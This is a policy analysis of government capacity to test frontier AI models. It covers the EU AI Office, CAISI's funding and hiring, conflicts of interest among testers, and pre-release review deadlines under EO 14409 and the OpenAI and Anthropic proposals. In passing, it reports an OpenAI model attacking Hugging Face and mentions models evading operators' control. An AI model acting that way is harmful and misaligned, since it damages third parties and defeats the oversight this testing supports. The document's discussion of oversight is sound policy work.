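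### What can the EU AI Office do?

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a class that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission can revise that figure without a new law. Winter and Bullock faulted California's SB 1047 for lacking this flexibility.

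To enforce the rules, the office can first demand documents and information from the provider. If these don't settle whether the provider is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can require access to the model through the provider's interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it.

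If the evaluation raises a serious concern, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million, about forty times CAISI's annual budget.

A provider still doesn't need the office's approval to release a model. The Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, so the office has much less power over a model that a company in California uses only for its own research.

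The EU AI Office's technical strength is harder to judge than its powers. When the Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only one of the five units was specifically for AI safety, and the staff also have to write guidance, coordinate national authorities and promote European AI. Comparing the 140 with the staff of a specialist testing institute would therefore overstate the office's testing capacity. The office also has no budget of its own that is easy to compare with CAISI's appropriation, because it is part of the Commission.

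A shortage of testers would limit the office's powers in practice. A company that loses access to the European market or is heavily fined can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, where the Commission would have to defend its evidence against the engineers who built the model. Hiring outside experts may help, but officials need expertise of their own to hire them well, as Pahlka and Greenway argue about contractors.

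### How much would be enough?

Proposals for CAISI's budget range from $20 million to more than $150 million a year. The $20 million figure is from the AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill that would write CAISI into law. President Trump's fiscal 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal 2026, *NIST Budget Update*).

The $84 million that Watney cites is the Institute for Progress's estimate for a CAISI with 184 staff. Fist and colleagues treat it as a minimum and note that the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has recommended $50–100 million. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a broader bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) circulated in June 2026. The bill would authorise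 $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The Federation of American Scientists estimates setup and yearly costs separately, giving a range for each.

| Proposal | Yearly sum | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | CAISI's present work, somewhat expanded |
| President's request for 2027 | $28 million | Tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, study of Chinese models, and tracking of AI progress |
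| Institute for Progress | At least $84 million | 184 staff, with placements inside AI companies, a network of outside evaluators, and contracts for safety and security work |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | Voluntary standards and guidelines, evaluations, and monitoring of AI progress |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | 80–150 technical staff, a highly secure computing facility, safety research, and emergency warnings to the president |

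The $20 million is twice CAISI's appropriation but only a third more than it has this year with the loan. Charlie Bullock, who co-wrote *Radical Optionality*, told Transformer that the money would let CAISI do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". With $28 million, CAISI would still have less than a third of the estimated British budget. The Institute for Progress's $84 million would roughly match the British figure. That is about $456,000 per employee, which would presumably have to cover computing and outside contracts as well as salaries.

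The set-up cost in the Federation of American Scientists' memo applies to a different kind of testing, in which testers run the model themselves. They can do a good deal through a company's own interface without holding a copy of the model, but some evaluations require the weights and somewhere to run them. According to the memo, this doesn't take an enormous machine. Other researchers have estimated that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models.

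The difficulty is protecting the facility. A government cluster holding the weights of several leading models, and perhaps secret data for tests on nuclear weapons design, would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The memo calls for a core facility with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to withstand attacks by nation-states. Less sensitive tests could run on computers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. If nobody builds the secure core, the memo concludes, any model weights CAISI holds will be at an unacceptable risk of theft.

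Fist and colleagues' proposal to place CAISI staff inside the companies might solve part of the problem, because testers could go where the weights are stored. But they would depend on the company for the computers, the tools and the version of the model they examined. A secure public facility costs more but lets officials check a company's results without relying on the company's systems.

If all the set-up money were spent in the first year, the memo's proposal would cost $222 million to $430 million that year. The memo called for construction of the secure facility to begin 12 to 18 months after the start, with full capacity to follow and early 2027 as the target. CAISI's appropriation then stayed at $10 million, so that target can no longer be met.

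None of these figures is a tested cost estimate. A fellow on a part-time policy programme wrote the Federation's memo, and the Institute for Progress was campaigning for a larger CAISI when it published its estimate. Obernolte has said that the right amount is probably close to $100 million, but that nobody can yet know exactly what CAISI will need. Still, groups with quite different politics have arrived at $50 million or more. They disagree mostly about how much larger CAISI should become. Congress has so far kept CAISI's appropriation flat.

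### What would a statute change?

CAISI exists because two administrations wanted it. Congress has never authorised it in law, so a commerce secretary could close it or change its job without Congress repealing a law. At the hearing MeriTalk covered, Obernolte argued that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create its own agency, and that the work needed a long-term mission.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would make CAISI harder to abolish and put its main duties into law. CAISI currently manages the agreements with developers, evaluates foreign models and, at least in theory, coordinates federal agencies on AI risks, but no statute gives it any of these jobs. A more permanent office might also attract staff more easily.

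A statute of this kind would not make developers hand over their models, and neither developers nor the president would have to follow CAISI's advice. Unless the law also required CAISI to publish its assessments, an administration could keep withholding them.

The bill wouldn't guarantee any money. Congress funds agencies in two stages. An authorisation sets out what an agency may do and often how much it may receive, and a separate appropriation provides the cash. The $20 million in the bill is an authorisation. Several members of the Science Committee wanted more, but House rules stopped the committee from exceeding the Appropriations Committee's ceiling. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it, while Transformer's sources say that the rules blocked such amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The bill authorises $8 million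 less than the president requested for 2027.

Lawmakers also disagree about where CAISI belongs. The bill orders a study of whether to move it out of NIST and whether it needs more powers and money. The draft Great American AI Act would move it elsewhere within the Commerce Department and have it license private auditors. According to Transformer's sources, some members have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State, because Commerce exists to promote business and CAISI may have to report that a valuable product is dangerous.

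Fist and colleagues would keep CAISI in the Commerce Department, which already has the government's leading experts on semiconductors and the office that controls AI chip exports. Although their argument is persuasive on technical knowledge, keeping CAISI there wouldn't remove the conflict of interest. But moving it would force a small office to rebuild its working relationships just as its workload was growing.

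The administration supports putting CAISI into law, but it has changed how it describes CAISI's purpose. Earlier in 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told Congress that CAISI should concentrate on standards, which NIST does well. In July, the same week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the company Hugging Face, he emphasised "testing and evaluation" and agreed that CAISI could use more resources. He suggested recruiting experts to serve temporarily.

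### The bill and the budget in December 2026

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It was one of eleven bills that Obernolte and Trahan had made out of their larger draft, which would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees. None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December.

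In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation, including $100 million a year for CAISI, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. Any bill that hasn't passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters have to start again.

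Combining the bills could make CAISI's part harder to pass. Both parties on the Science Committee supported that part, and the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the extra money. But the larger package also includes a much more divisive plan to override some state AI laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was already rewriting the bill on frontier safety and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they have less reason to accept a compromise in December. They may well support a stronger CAISI, but they will want to write the surrounding rules themselves.

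Congress has also not finished the appropriation. In April a group of House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). Gates and Szakal show that this bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president asked for and about 14 percent less than in 2026. Any large increase for CAISI would therefore have to come at the expense of other NIST laboratories. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a draft awaiting the committee's markup on 12 November.

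Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that a stopgap law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. Such laws usually cover the rest of the government too, so CAISI is probably operating on last year's $10 million and the second half of its loan. If Congress extends the stopgap unchanged, CAISI will enter 2027 with the same appropriation it had in fiscal 2024.

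## What would it take to hire enough technical staff?

Even with a larger appropriation, CAISI would have to find people who can test a frontier model, then get them through federal hiring. Most people with those skills work at AI companies, which pay far more than the government can. The ordinary hiring process is also bad at recognising qualified applicants.

### One researcher's way into government

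A machine-learning researcher who wants to leave an AI company and test models for a federal agency might apply through the competitive service. This is the ordinary civil service route, in which agencies advertise jobs and rank applicants under common rules.

An applicant first has to find the advertisement. Before posting a job, the agency assigns it to a standard occupation and a pay grade, and the resulting title may tell an outsider little about the work. *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (Yu, Ruiz and colleagues, 2025), a collection of reform proposals from four policy organisations, gives the example of a technical AI policy job listed as "IT Specialist".

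She then rates her own abilities in a questionnaire. For about 90 percent of open jobs, a human resources specialist with no background in the subject reads the answers. The specialist doesn't verify the ratings and looks for similarities between the résumé and the job description. An applicant who claims to be an expert in everything and repeats the description's wording will do well, while a researcher who rates herself honestly and sends the short résumé that companies expect may be screened out.

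Next the agency applies veterans' preference, which moves many veterans up the list. According to Yu and colleagues, only the top three résumés then reach the hiring manager, although agencies can also sort applicants into broad quality groups. If nobody on the list can do the job, the manager has to start again.

A federal agency sets a new technical employee's pay by the grade of the job. According to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, the main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. An agency could add a bonus of up to 25 percent of salary and an award of up to $10,000 without outside approval, but the total could not normally exceed $250,600. That is at most about half the median pay of software engineers at AI companies, which is above $500,000 according to the brief. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's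 central human resources agency, can allow higher pay for jobs it considers critical.

She may also have to sell most of her shares in technology companies, because federal officials generally can't work on matters that affect their own finances. If her employer isn't publicly traded, she may struggle to find a buyer. For classified work, such as testing what information a model can produce about nuclear weapons, she needs a security clearance, which can add months.

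Yu and colleagues say that agencies often take six to nine months to fill critical technical jobs, while technology companies can hire in weeks. If Pahlka is right that an AI system goes out of date in four months, the systems available when someone applied for one of these agency jobs would be out of date before they started work.

### Letting experts judge experts

Low pay helps explain why some experts never apply, but Pahlka is more concerned about those who apply and aren't hired. In an opinion piece for The Hill, she and her co-authors describe managers who have to reject "slate after slate of unqualified candidates" because the hiring process doesn't select for the skills they need. They object to a system in which technical people are told to sell televisions and laptops for a year before applying again.

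Self-assessment favours applicants who are confident and familiar with the system. An expert who knows the limits of her knowledge may give herself a lower score than a beginner would. GovLoop's *New Hiring Pilot Could Help Agencies Find Qualified Candidates Faster* repeats one official's example of an applicant who claimed to be qualified to manage the national petroleum reserve after working as a petrol station attendant. A manager who receives a long list of such applicants may give up and choose nobody (Government Executive, 2019). Federal Times' *Can agencies improve hiring by letting current feds in on the process* (2019) quotes the head of the U.S. Digital Service, then a technology unit in the White House, as saying that managers chose nobody for nearly half of publicly advertised technical jobs at grade 12, a fairly senior grade.

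The Digital Service and OPM tried a different method that year at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Interior Department. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019), each department's own experts first agreed with human resources staff on what a recruit would need to know from day one. The experts read two or three pages of each applicant's work history and interviewed the promising ones by telephone. Those who passed had a second interview, which tested a different level of knowledge. Only people who passed both counted as qualified, and the department applied veterans' preference only after that.

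| | Applicants found qualified | Share of applicants found qualified | People selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS, earlier hiring | 124 | 51% | 3 |
| HHS, trial | 36 | 22% | 7 |
| Interior, earlier hiring | 73 | 95% | 0 |
| Interior, trial | 25 | 11% | 13 |

Managers received far fewer names and hired more of them. They selected 52 percent of the qualified applicants at Interior, up from none, and 19 percent at HHS, up from 2 percent. The departments did this under existing law.

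The evidence is encouraging but thin, because the team that ran the trials also wrote the report, and Interior's earlier figures come from a single round of hiring. Both departments stopped taking applications on the day they received their hundredth, which took only two days. The report acknowledges that this favours fast applicants and people who know about the job in advance.

The method also saved less time than its supporters suggest. Managers made their first selections 11 to 16 days after receiving the list, compared with a government average of 37 days. The 63 percent cut in hiring time that Yu and colleagues describe applies only to this last stage. Producing the list took three and a half months at HHS and two and a half at Interior.

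Later rounds show that the method can work on a larger scale. The U.S. Digital Service eventually counted 17 completed rounds involving 42 agencies. Of 6,450 applicants, 933 qualified, managers selected 406, and 274 accepted. About a third of the people selected had not accepted a job, and better screening can't do much about that. That share was smaller in a round for customer-experience specialists, where *CX hiring pilot* reports that 17 of the 22 people selected had accepted so far.

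CAISI would find it hard to run such a hiring round alone. The Digital Service's guide, *Subject Matter Expert Qualification Assessments*, recommends the method when an agency has at least five vacancies. According to the trial report, more than 100 to 200 applications will overwhelm a panel of eight to ten experts. In a small testing office, the experts on the panel would be the same people needed to test models.

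Several agencies could share the work by running one hiring round and choosing from the same list of candidates. In early 2024, OPM aimed to make 700 hires through 28 shared rounds by September 2025. In the Chance to Compete Act of 2024, Congress told agencies to prioritize technical assessments over self-reported qualifications. Agencies will need to retrain their human resources staff to do this properly.

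### Special ways to hire

Better screening does nothing about pay, shares or clearances. Agencies can already bypass parts of the ordinary hiring process in several ways, and advocates want to add others.

| Route | Legal basis | What it makes easier | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-hire authority | Federal hiring law lets OPM grant it where candidates are scarce or the need is critical. It covers technical AI jobs through 2028. | The agency can skip most ranking rules. | Normal pay limits still apply. |
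| Excepted service | The president can exempt jobs from competitive hiring. OPM manages the exemptions, including those known as Schedules A and B. | Managers can recruit a particular person. | The job needs to fit an exemption. |
| CHIPS-style authority | Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 to support American semiconductor production. | The programme could recruit quickly and offer better pay. | CAISI would need similar authority of its own. |
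| Highly qualified experts | A 2003 law gives the Pentagon this power. | The Pentagon can bypass hiring rules and the usual pay range for a limited number of people. | It doesn't cover civilian agencies. |
| Temporary secondment | The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows loans of staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. | The home institution can share the cost. | It doesn't cover AI companies. |
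| Part-time reserve | An existing category, "special government employee", allows up to 130 days' work a year. | Experts can keep their private jobs. | Their employers may have a stake in the results. |

Direct-hire authority deals with much of the screening problem, and agencies already use it for AI jobs. But the America First Policy Institute says that attracting suitable candidates is harder than selecting them. More generous pay rules would help attract them. The institute wants Congress to let agency heads or their chief AI officers hire up to 20 AI experts on terms like the Pentagon's. Twenty experts would make a big difference at CAISI, which is much smaller than the Pentagon.

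OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, proposes hiring powers like those of the CHIPS programme. NIST ran much of that programme, so the Commerce Department has experience with such powers. OpenAI also wants AI researchers and engineers to be able to serve temporary "tours of duty". It has a direct interest in both proposals, because CAISI tests its models and some of the people on these tours would probably come from its staff.

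In December 2025 the Trump administration's OPM announced a similar program for the whole government, the U.S. Tech Force, which places groups of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years. It received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, which suggests that many technical people would consider public service if the government advertised the jobs. Far fewer would have the skills to test a frontier model. The agencies pay the fellows, and the America First Policy Institute proposes $50 million so that OPM can cover a third of each salary. That implies a salary of about $150,000 for each of 1,000 fellows, well below what an experienced AI researcher could earn elsewhere.

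A reserve like the one Watney proposes would be more useful in an emergency. The government would give its members security clearances in advance and call them in when, for example, a new model was unexpectedly good at attacking computer networks. The America First Policy Institute proposes starting with a $100 million pilot at the Department of War to cover pay and clearances.

Reservists would be awkward choices for CAISI's regular work because they would still be on a company's payroll. An OpenAI engineer could hardly judge an OpenAI model impartially, or a rival's, since a bad result for the rival could benefit her employer. CAISI would do better to draw its reservists from universities, security firms and companies that don't build frontier models.

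### What Britain offers

UK AISI has built a much larger staff without matching AI companies' pay. In 2025 it offered most of its technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year in combined civil service salary and technical allowance. The top of that range was about $190,000, close to the limit of the main US federal pay scale, so higher individual salaries can't be the main reason for its larger staff.

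The UK's AI Security Institute has had the money to create more jobs, and it has probably benefited from steadier political support. A Conservative government founded it, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it. It has also put people from AI companies in senior positions, including its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who previously worked at OpenAI.

### Staff cuts and the removal of Collin Burns

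People considering a job at CAISI have had less reason to expect it to be secure. By October 2024, a recruitment drive under President Biden had brought 250 AI specialists into the federal government. Four months later, *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) described the Trump administration's plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST. Probationary employees are mostly in their first year or two in a job, and agencies can dismiss them more easily than established staff. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, was only 15 months old, and press reports warned that the layoffs could "gut" it.

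Frazier overstates the threat by writing as though the 497 people on the list were all AI experts, when many of them probably worked on the CHIPS semiconductor programme. He was also describing planned cuts, and the institute survived with its technical reputation intact. But a government that cuts its newest employees first will lose many of its newest skills. The likely inclusion of CHIPS staff also suggests that special hiring powers can bring experts in quickly without protecting them from later cuts.

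In April 2026 CAISI lost its new leader, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commerce Department had picked him, but Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility towards Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising where Burns had worked.

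*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a milder account from a Commerce Department official, who said the department had "decided to move in a different direction" and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork when the department chose somebody else.

Anthropic was in a public dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. On any of these accounts, a higher salary would not have kept Burns in the job. Other researchers from AI companies could reasonably conclude that a dispute between their former employer and the president might end their government careers too.

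His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, the Commerce Department gave no reason, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily.

The instability continued into the autumn. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI.

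By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent head. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says other staff had left too. Some people thought closer ties to the White House might bring the centre more influence and money. Critics feared officials would soften or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. A researcher who wants her test results to count might be attracted by the prospect of more influence and money but put off by the risk of such interference.

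### Can testers come from the companies they test?

Burns's removal was a crude response to a real problem. The people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and many will want to go back. A tester might go easy on a former employer, or on a company she hopes to join. She might also take what she has learned about one company's unreleased model to a competitor.

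People who work on AI policy already move in both directions between government and industry. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) profiled Dean Ball in June 2026, the week he took a job at OpenAI after advising the White House on emerging technology. Ball worked on policy, but the same move is no less attractive to people who work on testing.

People have also objected to secondments. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Ben Buchanan joined the Biden White House from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The university kept paying him, and the government reimbursed it each month. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife was Open Philanthropy's main donor, was an early investor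 in Anthropic. In the White House, Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

Republican Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that such arrangements let large AI companies influence policy from inside the government. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The evidence shows shared connections and views, but not that a donor told anyone what to do. The Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

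The concern still matters for CAISI because only a small circle of people is arguing for a stronger testing office. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, employs Watney and is Transformer's main funder. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Making testers sell their shares removes the most obvious incentive to favour a company, but it may be expensive for them. Having them not test a former employer's models would cost them less. A recruit from Anthropic could still test models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, though CAISI would lose her advice on the systems she knew best, and she might be biased against her former employer's competitors. Neither rule would satisfy Cruz, whose complaint was about funding. Publishing who has paid each secondee, and who funds the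 institution that lent them, would address more of his complaint.

A ban on hiring anybody who had ever worked for a company whose models the government tests would exclude the most recruits. It would have ruled out Paul Christiano, who led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended and now heads AI safety at CAISI.

A waiting period after government service is harder to judge. American law limits when former officials can represent a new employer before the government on cases they handled, but it generally doesn't stop them from taking the job. A stricter rule might make testers wait a year before joining any company whose models they had examined. On the 2025 figures, somebody who served two years at $195,200 a year when she could have earned $500,000 a year would have given up about $610,000. An unpaid year of waiting would bring the total to about $1.1 million.

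Nobody can say with confidence how many people a waiting year would deter, but it would probably fall hardest on the mid-career researchers CAISI most needs. The government could reduce their loss by paying their salaries during that year. At the top of the pay scale, this would cost about $195,000 per departing researcher and reduce each researcher's loss to about $915,000. CAISI could keep the cost down by applying the rule only to people who had seen confidential details of unreleased models or had the final say on a test report.

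## What deadlines for model review have been ordered or proposed?

CAISI's reviewers will need time with each model, and developers will want to know when the review will end. Abundance writers tend to like deadlines on government decisions because companies can plan around them and agencies can't keep putting off hard cases. As of December 2026, no federal law sets a fixed period for an American agency to review a frontier model before its release. The United States has one voluntary scheme, which President Trump ordered in June, and several proposals for stricter ones.

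### The parts of a review deadline

Besides a length, such as 30 days, a review deadline needs rules on which models it covers, what starts the period, what can pause or extend it, what the reviewer may decide, what happens if the review is unfinished when the period ends (the default rule), and when a new version of a model needs a new review.

When a review period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a company tells the government about a new model on 1 March, gives testers an account on 6 March, and supplies a version with the refusals switched off on 15 March. If a 30-day period runs from the first notice, it ends on 31 March, and the testers have had the most revealing version for only 16 days. If it runs from full access, it ends on 14 April, but someone has to decide what counts as full access, and the developer and the testers could easily disagree.

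An extension adds days to the review period, whereas a pause stops the count of days while the reviewer waits for something from the developer. Pauses keep a developer from gaining by answering questions slowly, but if they are unlimited, an overworked office can keep asking questions and never reach its deadline.

The default rule matters more when the reviewer has more power. If CAISI can only give advice, a missed deadline means the advice comes late or not at all, but if it can forbid a release, the default rule may decide whether the public gets the model.

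New versions are the hardest to handle, because developers keep changing their models after release. If a company makes a substantial update every six weeks and each one needs a 30-day review, it has an update under review for 30 of every 42 days. If reviews take 60 days, the next update is ready before the last review ends. But if updates never need a review, a company could submit a modest version and make it much more capable afterwards. A workable scheme needs a threshold for how much a model can change before it must be reviewed again, which is harder to define than a deadline.

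Four American schemes cover enough of these points to compare. Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. OpenAI published its blueprint for a federal law the same day, and Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* that month. The fourth is the American AI Security Act, a House bill from November described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

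| | Executive Order 14409 | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, but voluntary for developers | Company proposal | Company proposal | Bill in committee |
| Main reviewer | National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | CAISI | An independent evaluator, with a government agency behind it | NSA |
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | The most capable, once CAISI is ready | Those that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, from developers with large AI revenue or spending | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules |
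| When the review comes | Before release to trusted partners | Before public release | Regularly, alongside risk reports at least every six months | Before first release |
| Length | Up to 30 days | A period set by statute, with no number suggested | No fixed period | 30 days |
| Extension | None mentioned | None mentioned | None needed | One, of 30 days |
| What the reviewer may do | Test the model | Test it and recommend safeguards | Publish a judgement, on which the agency may act | Make recommendations that the developer generally has to carry out |
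| If time runs out | Nothing stops release | Release "without penalty" | Too little time for the evaluator counts as a violation | Release may go ahead |
| New versions | Not mentioned | New review above a threshold still to be set | New system card if the model is materially more capable or less well guarded | New review after substantial modification |

### What does Executive Order 14409 provide?

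An earlier draft of Trump's order reportedly gave the government 90 days to review models. Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order he eventually signed gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under that framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners".

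The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release. Trusted partners are organisations that the developer and the government choose together to receive a model early, so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it gave its Mythos model to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release. News reports have often described the 30 days less precisely, as coming before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes a programme for sharing models before developers release them to the public.

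If a company plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September. The public release might follow in November or on 2 October, because the order sets no minimum length for the partner stage. If a company released a model straight to the public, there would be no partner release date from which to count back the start of the government's access.

The words "up to" also make 30 days a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days of access would still comply. No official has to finish a test or reach a conclusion by the thirtieth day. The order sets a period of access, which becomes a review deadline only if the agencies and the developers treat it as one.

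The NSA's director has the main say in which models are covered. The departments first develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director then consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others, and sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The text is slightly less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model, since developers are to ask "the Federal Government" whether theirs meets it, but the natural reading is that the director decides that too.

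A developer may struggle to predict the answer because the benchmark is classified and officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A compute threshold such as 10<sup>25</sup> operations is a cruder guide to danger, but a company can check before training starts whether a model will exceed it.

The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking would fall outside the order even if it could help somebody make a pathogen or evaded its operators' control by other means. The departments that the designers must consult include Commerce, through the director of NIST, but the order doesn't mention CAISI.

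Under another clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so the 30 days can't be read as a waiting period. The clause doesn't stop Congress from creating a licence, and a separate provision preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government for failing to follow it, so a developer that wanted a quick answer would have no legal means of getting one.

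Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported in early August that the agencies had met their own deadline for completing the framework. The White House then invited the industry to a meeting about the framework but didn't publish the text. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it, and at the end of October the White House's cyber office refused to release it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An official index lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

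Those seven pages may well specify what starts the 30 days, or what happens when a developer updates a covered model, but outsiders can't check. Neither the companies nor the government has to disclose who took part or what the tests found, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

### OpenAI would put the deadline on the government

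OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and judge the risk of the system in the form the public would get. The evaluation would cover much more than a hacking benchmark does, including biological weapons, loss of control and AI systems that speed up AI research.

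The duty would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. That sequence is sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say who would decide that CAISI was ready, or by what measure. Congress could postpone the duty indefinitely, without voting against it, by keeping CAISI's funding at $10 million a year.

CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and explain its response. This would restore some of the public pressure that CAISI lost when it had to stop publishing in June.

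OpenAI wants a "defined statutory timeline" for each evaluation but doesn't say how long it should be. If CAISI misses the deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer may release the model without penalty. The examples are all shortages on the government's side. As it stands, the rule suits a company waiting to sell a product, because it has no exception for reviews that run late because the developer was slow to provide access, and no pause for missing information. Legislators could add both without changing the rest of the scheme.

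OpenAI also recommends that federal agencies ban from government computers any frontier system that has not been through "a recognized safety evaluation". This could slightly weaken the default rule. A model released because CAISI ran out of time might be available to every customer except the federal government. That would depend on whether a private evaluator's report counted as recognised, which the blueprint does not specify.

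OpenAI asks for clear thresholds for when CAISI must evaluate a new version of a model. It particularly wants to protect what it calls iterative deployment, in which a company releases a model in stages and improves it as people use it. Companies could also share unreleased models with outside testers before or during CAISI's review, so outside scrutiny would not have to be limited to the 30 or 60 days, or whatever period Congress chose.

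OpenAI proposes separate, periodic assessments for models that a company uses only internally. Organisations certified by CAISI would carry them out, and would also assess the security of the weights and progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. The assessments would not depend on a release date, so a company couldn't avoid them by keeping its best model internal.

### Anthropic would put the burden on the developer

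Anthropic's framework has no review deadline in the usual sense. A developer would have to give an independent evaluator enough time and could face penalties for giving too little.

The rule covers only developers that meet two conditions. They must develop models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. They must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. However dangerous its model, a developer that meets the first condition and earns $400 million a year from AI would be covered if it spent $1.2 billion on research and development, but not if it spent $900 million.

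The financial threshold exempts small companies, most of which will never build a frontier model. It has the same weakness that DeepSeek exposed in California's SB 1047. Anthropic accepts that training costs may fall and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

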